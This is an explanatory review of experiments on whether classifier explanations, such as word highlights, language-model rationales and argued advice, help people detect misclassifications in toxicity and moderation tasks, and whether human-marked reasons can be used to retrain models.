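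## Whether explanations help people find and correct errors

An explanation can correctly identify why a classifier made a decision without helping the reader. For example, a moderator who knows which words led a classifier to flag a comment must still decide whether to overrule it. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people the same texts with and without explanations and counting how often their answers are correct.

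### Highlights on toxic comments

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) had 480 crowd workers each judge 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. For every comment, 54 other people had already said whether they found it toxic. The workers predicted what share of those people had said yes, choosing one of four ranges, such as 50% to 75%, so even contested comments had a right answer.

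Some workers saw a classifier's prediction, its attribution (red highlighting on the words it scored as toxic), or both. The researchers chose many comments that the classifier had misjudged, so that workers would have errors to catch. The classifier picked the right range for only 37.5% of the comments in the study, compared with 86% of ordinary comments. In the instructions, the researchers warned workers that it was not entirely reliable.

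| What workers saw besides the comment | Right range | Agreed with the classifier | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

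Seeing the classifier's prediction made workers more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Adding highlights changed neither their accuracy nor how often they agreed with the classifier. Two simpler kinds of highlighting did no better. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy, so it could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one.

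When workers saw highlights without a prediction, they missed more toxic comments and wrongly labeled fewer harmless ones as toxic. Carton and colleagues think that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked the rest. The classifier also highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as harmless, so a comment without highlights may have looked safe. The one clear benefit was speed, since highlights removed the delay that the prediction had caused.

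Highlights may have failed because the offensive words were easy to find, while the hard part was judging how many people would object to them, which highlighting can't show. A written explanation can state what is objectionable. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) gave people judging toxic posts a statement of the prejudice that each post implied. On hard toxic posts, performance improved by 7.2% when experts had written the statements but by only 2.4% when a model had, partly because the model sometimes missed the veiled prejudice. These statements explain the post rather than a classifier's decision, so the study doesn't show whether people benefit from knowing why a model made its prediction.

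### Reading a model's reasons and answering again

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models' self-explanations help people answer questions. Five people answered each question, read a self-explanation and answered again. The researchers called an explanation "useful" if the majority answer changed from wrong to right, "not useful" if the second majority answer was wrong, and "unsure" if both were right.

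On yes-or-no questions, 20% of GPT-3's explanations were classed as useful, 26% as not useful and 54% as unsure. For T5-Large, a much smaller model trained on the task, the figures were 15%, 44% and 41%. T5-Large answered more of the questions correctly (67% against 60%), but fewer of its explanations were useful.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that many explanations misled people, but their "not useful" category covers both people who switched to a wrong answer and people who were wrong all along. So with GPT-3's explanations, accuracy could have risen by 20 points, if nobody was misled, or fallen by about 5, if everyone in that category had started out right. Their follow-up is better evidence of harm, because people often did worse on related questions after reading a "not useful" explanation than before.

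A false explanation could also be useful. One dated the start of the Harlem Renaissance, a Black American cultural movement of the 1920s, to the late 1600s. It still led people to the right answer, that the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the movement.

The models are now obsolete, and the task was question answering, not text classification. Joshi and colleagues left out natural language inference (NLI) because people were already better at it than the models, so they had less to learn from an explanation.

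### Wrong suggestions from newer models

Later language models write more fluent explanations, including for wrong answers. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. These results fit Fok and Weld's argument, cited in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), that explanations rarely improve people's decisions because they don't help people verify the answer.

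*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of presenting AI advice for content moderation. Participants in Germany looked through a feed of 12 posts and reported the two illegal ones under a provision of German law. One group of 150 saw a single suggested provision with a short justification. Another 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. The advice was right for one illegal post, but the researchers had made it favour a wrong provision for the other.

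| Form of advice | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a justification | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

On these figures, the single suggestion would produce more correct reports only if the AI was right more than about 86% of the time. That threshold is rough, because the difference in the first column could be due to chance. People also took longer to decide with the arguments (a median of 236 seconds, compared with 204), and the arguments did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports.

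The experiment doesn't show whether the justification made people accept wrong suggestions, because no group saw a suggestion without one. The group that saw arguments may have done better simply because the interface didn't select a wrong answer for them.

People also notice some faults in an explanation more readily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about a moral situation and its reasoning, then asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported one in 69% of cases where the researchers had planted a contradiction, 66% where they had added an invented detail and 39% where they had removed a necessary step. They also reported an error in 16% of cases where the reasoning was sound. Removed steps were the hardest of the three faults to notice, and a model's self-explanation has this fault when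 it leaves out a shortcut the model used.

Confident wording lowered the odds of people reporting an error by about 39%. People who agreed with the verdict also reported fewer errors, which Park and colleagues interpret as a sign that agreement makes people less critical. But the researchers asked people about errors before asking whether they agreed, so noticing an error may have made people less willing to agree.

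Advice did help in one toxicity study. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a language model trained to point out features of a conversation that an earlier judgement probably missed. The 232 participants saw how one demographic group had labelled each conversation and predicted the majority label of a wider population. They were right 49.8% of the time without further help, 48.2% with another model's prediction and 60.9% with the features. The prediction contained at least as much relevant information as the features, so the form of the advice mattered. But the features were selected because they helped to correct the earlier labels, whereas an attribution is meant to describe what influenced the model's own prediction.

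### Marking bad reasons and retraining

People can also use explanations to repair a model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, describe a loop in which a person inspects explanations and marks the reasons that look wrong, and developers use those marks to update the model. Developers can edit the model's weights directly, remove or correct misleading training material, or change the training procedure. They can then generate new explanations and repeat the process.

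Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and showed crowd workers LIME's word scores for ten of its predictions. Workers marked the words they considered irrelevant, and the researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did this three times, and each time the classifier did better on texts from other sources.

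Corrections that improve individual predictions can make the model worse overall. To avoid this, *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) asked people about the model's internal features instead. The classifier was a small neural network that reduced each text to 30 numbers, the features, before choosing a class. For each feature, the researchers made a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most strongly. Ten crowd workers chose which class the cloud suited, or answered that it could be either. If the majority didn't choose the class the model used the feature for, the researchers switched the feature off. They then retrained the last step of the network.

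They also used posts about Christianity and atheism, and switched off about 14 of the 30 features based on the workers' answers. F1 (averaged over the two classes) fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same collection, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on religious and atheist web pages. One would expect this from removing a shortcut. Many of the strongest clues for atheism had been the names of people who posted in the newsgroup, such as Keith and Schneider, which are useless for classifying web pages.

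Switching off 14 random features would have been a useful comparison, since a simpler model might do better on unfamiliar texts whichever features were removed. In a separate experiment on product and restaurant reviews, though, switching off the features people rated highest did much more damage than switching off those they rated lowest, so people's judgements of the word clouds did contain information about the features.

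The method worked less well for bias. An abusive-language classifier tended to label texts about women as abusive, and the crowd workers' choices made this bias worse. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and the workers left these features on. One annotator then switched off every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced most measures of bias but lowered F1 by up to four points. The problem had also been visible to the workers in the word clouds, but they had judged the features relevant.

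### Training on the words people marked

Researchers can also try to correct a model's reasons during training. If a hate speech classifier makes mistakes because it relies on the wrong words, training it to use the words that people marked should reduce those mistakes. Eilertsen and colleagues developed an attention training method, Supervised Rational Attention, that tests whether relying on the wrong words causes the mistakes.

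Besides the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, their method adds a second one for attention that doesn't match the human highlights. Leaving out technical details, the total for a post of $L$ words is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{label}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(a_i - r_i)^2,$$

where $\ell_{\text{label}}$ is the usual penalty and $a_i$ is the share of attention on word $i$. The value of $r_i$ is 1 if at least half of the annotators who gave highlights marked the word, and 0 otherwise. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the match counts. The second penalty applies only to offensive and hateful posts with highlights. *Disagreeing Rationales* criticises this approach for merging the views of annotators who may reasonably disagree.

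If the merged highlights in the 14-word river post are "People from across the river" and "steal" (six words), putting all the attention on "coins" gives an average squared difference of 0.50. Spreading attention evenly over the whole post gives 0.37, and spreading it evenly over only the six highlighted words gives 0.30, the lowest possible value. The difference can't reach zero because the attention shares must add up to 1, while each highlighted word has a target of 1.

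Eilertsen and colleagues trained versions with $\alpha$ from 0 to 100. On HateXplain, the overlap score between attention and human highlights rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while label F1 stayed about the same. On the Portuguese comments, the overlap score rose from 0 to 0.751. Label F1 was 0.903 without the second penalty and 0.910 with $\alpha = 10$, their main setting. It peaked at 0.921 with $\alpha = 0.5$, where the overlap score was still far below its highest value.

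The fairness results look mixed. Each fairness score measures how well the model ranks toxic posts above harmless ones in a particular comparison:

| Posts compared | Published BERT | With attention training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and harmless posts that both mention an identity group | 0.762 | 0.714 |
| Harmless posts that mention a group, toxic posts that don't | 0.709 | 0.718 |
| Toxic posts that mention a group, harmless posts that don't | 0.757 | 0.835 |

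However, the attention training probably didn't cause the drop in the first row. That score stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 for every value of $\alpha$, including 0 (no attention training). The published BERT figures come from earlier work by Mathew and colleagues, and a difference between the two set-ups probably explains the gap. Such a difference could also explain the improvement in the last row.

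### What the flat accuracy implies

The mismatch between the model's words and people's words was probably not the main cause of the errors, because accuracy hardly changed when the match became much better. Similarly, when Mathew and colleagues earlier trained BERT on highlights, its accuracy rose by less than one point.

This inference assumes that the training changed how the model reached its labels. Eilertsen and colleagues adjusted only one of BERT's 144 sets of attention weights, and the rest of the network may have kept using the same clues. Their mixed faithfulness scores do not rule this out. If so, the training corrected the explanation but not the reasoning, and the diagnosis remains untested.

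The test posts also came from the same collection as the training posts. Shortcuts usually work on such posts, so removing them may not improve accuracy and may even lower it, as it did for the posts about religion. Testing the trained classifiers on posts from another platform would show whether better-matched attention helps where the shortcuts fail.

Questionable labels may also have limited the improvement. Eilertsen and colleagues identified 335 test posts whose labels seemed inconsistent, and accuracy rose from 0.696 to 0.814 when they left those posts out. The test set had about 2,000 posts, so the model must have been marked wrong on nearly nine in ten of those removed. They found these posts by analysing the model's predictions, so the new score is probably too high, and they accept that some of the labels may reflect legitimate disagreement. When Muhumuza and colleagues' model was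 marked wrong, its label had also often matched a dissenting annotator's, and changing the model's attention cannot correct an "error" of that kind.

### Experts and whole datasets

Most of these experiments asked lay people to judge one text at a time. Supporters of explanations can reply that experts would use them better, or that explanations are more useful for finding patterns across a dataset.

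There is little evidence about experts. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend that developers or domain experts inspect the explanations, but mainly because seeing a model's bad reasons can reduce ordinary users' trust. The annotator who reduced the bias in the abuse classifier had a stricter rule than the crowd workers, so the improvement may have come from better instructions rather than expertise. In an interview study for *ComplLLM*, two physicians said that most of the features the system picked out of X-ray reports made medical sense, but the study didn't measure whether their diagnoses improved. A fair test would give experts and lay people the same texts, with and without explanations.

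Expertise also can't make up for an attribution that misses the cause, as some methods did with planted shortcuts.

The evidence for the second reply is better. The word clouds in *FIND* summarised a whole training set, and people used them to improve a classifier's performance on new texts. Hedderich and colleagues also used error patterns drawn from a whole dataset to choose better training sentences.

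Explanations can help find errors even when nobody reads them individually. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), language models labelled classroom dialogue and justified each label, and the researchers used the wording of the justifications to predict which labels were wrong. Explanations for correct labels tended to be short and point to something in the dialogue, while those for wrong labels tended to be longer and more hesitant. The developers of a hate speech system described in *Explain the Flag* (2026) also noticed that its explanations for misclassified texts often contained extra and sometimes irrelevant detail.

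Developers can use hesitant wording in explanations to decide which labels to check, but not to learn what caused the errors. This works even if the explanations aren't faithful, as long as hesitation is more common for wrong labels than for right ones. It could stop working if developers train models to sound more confident, because hesitation would no longer distinguish the wrong labels.
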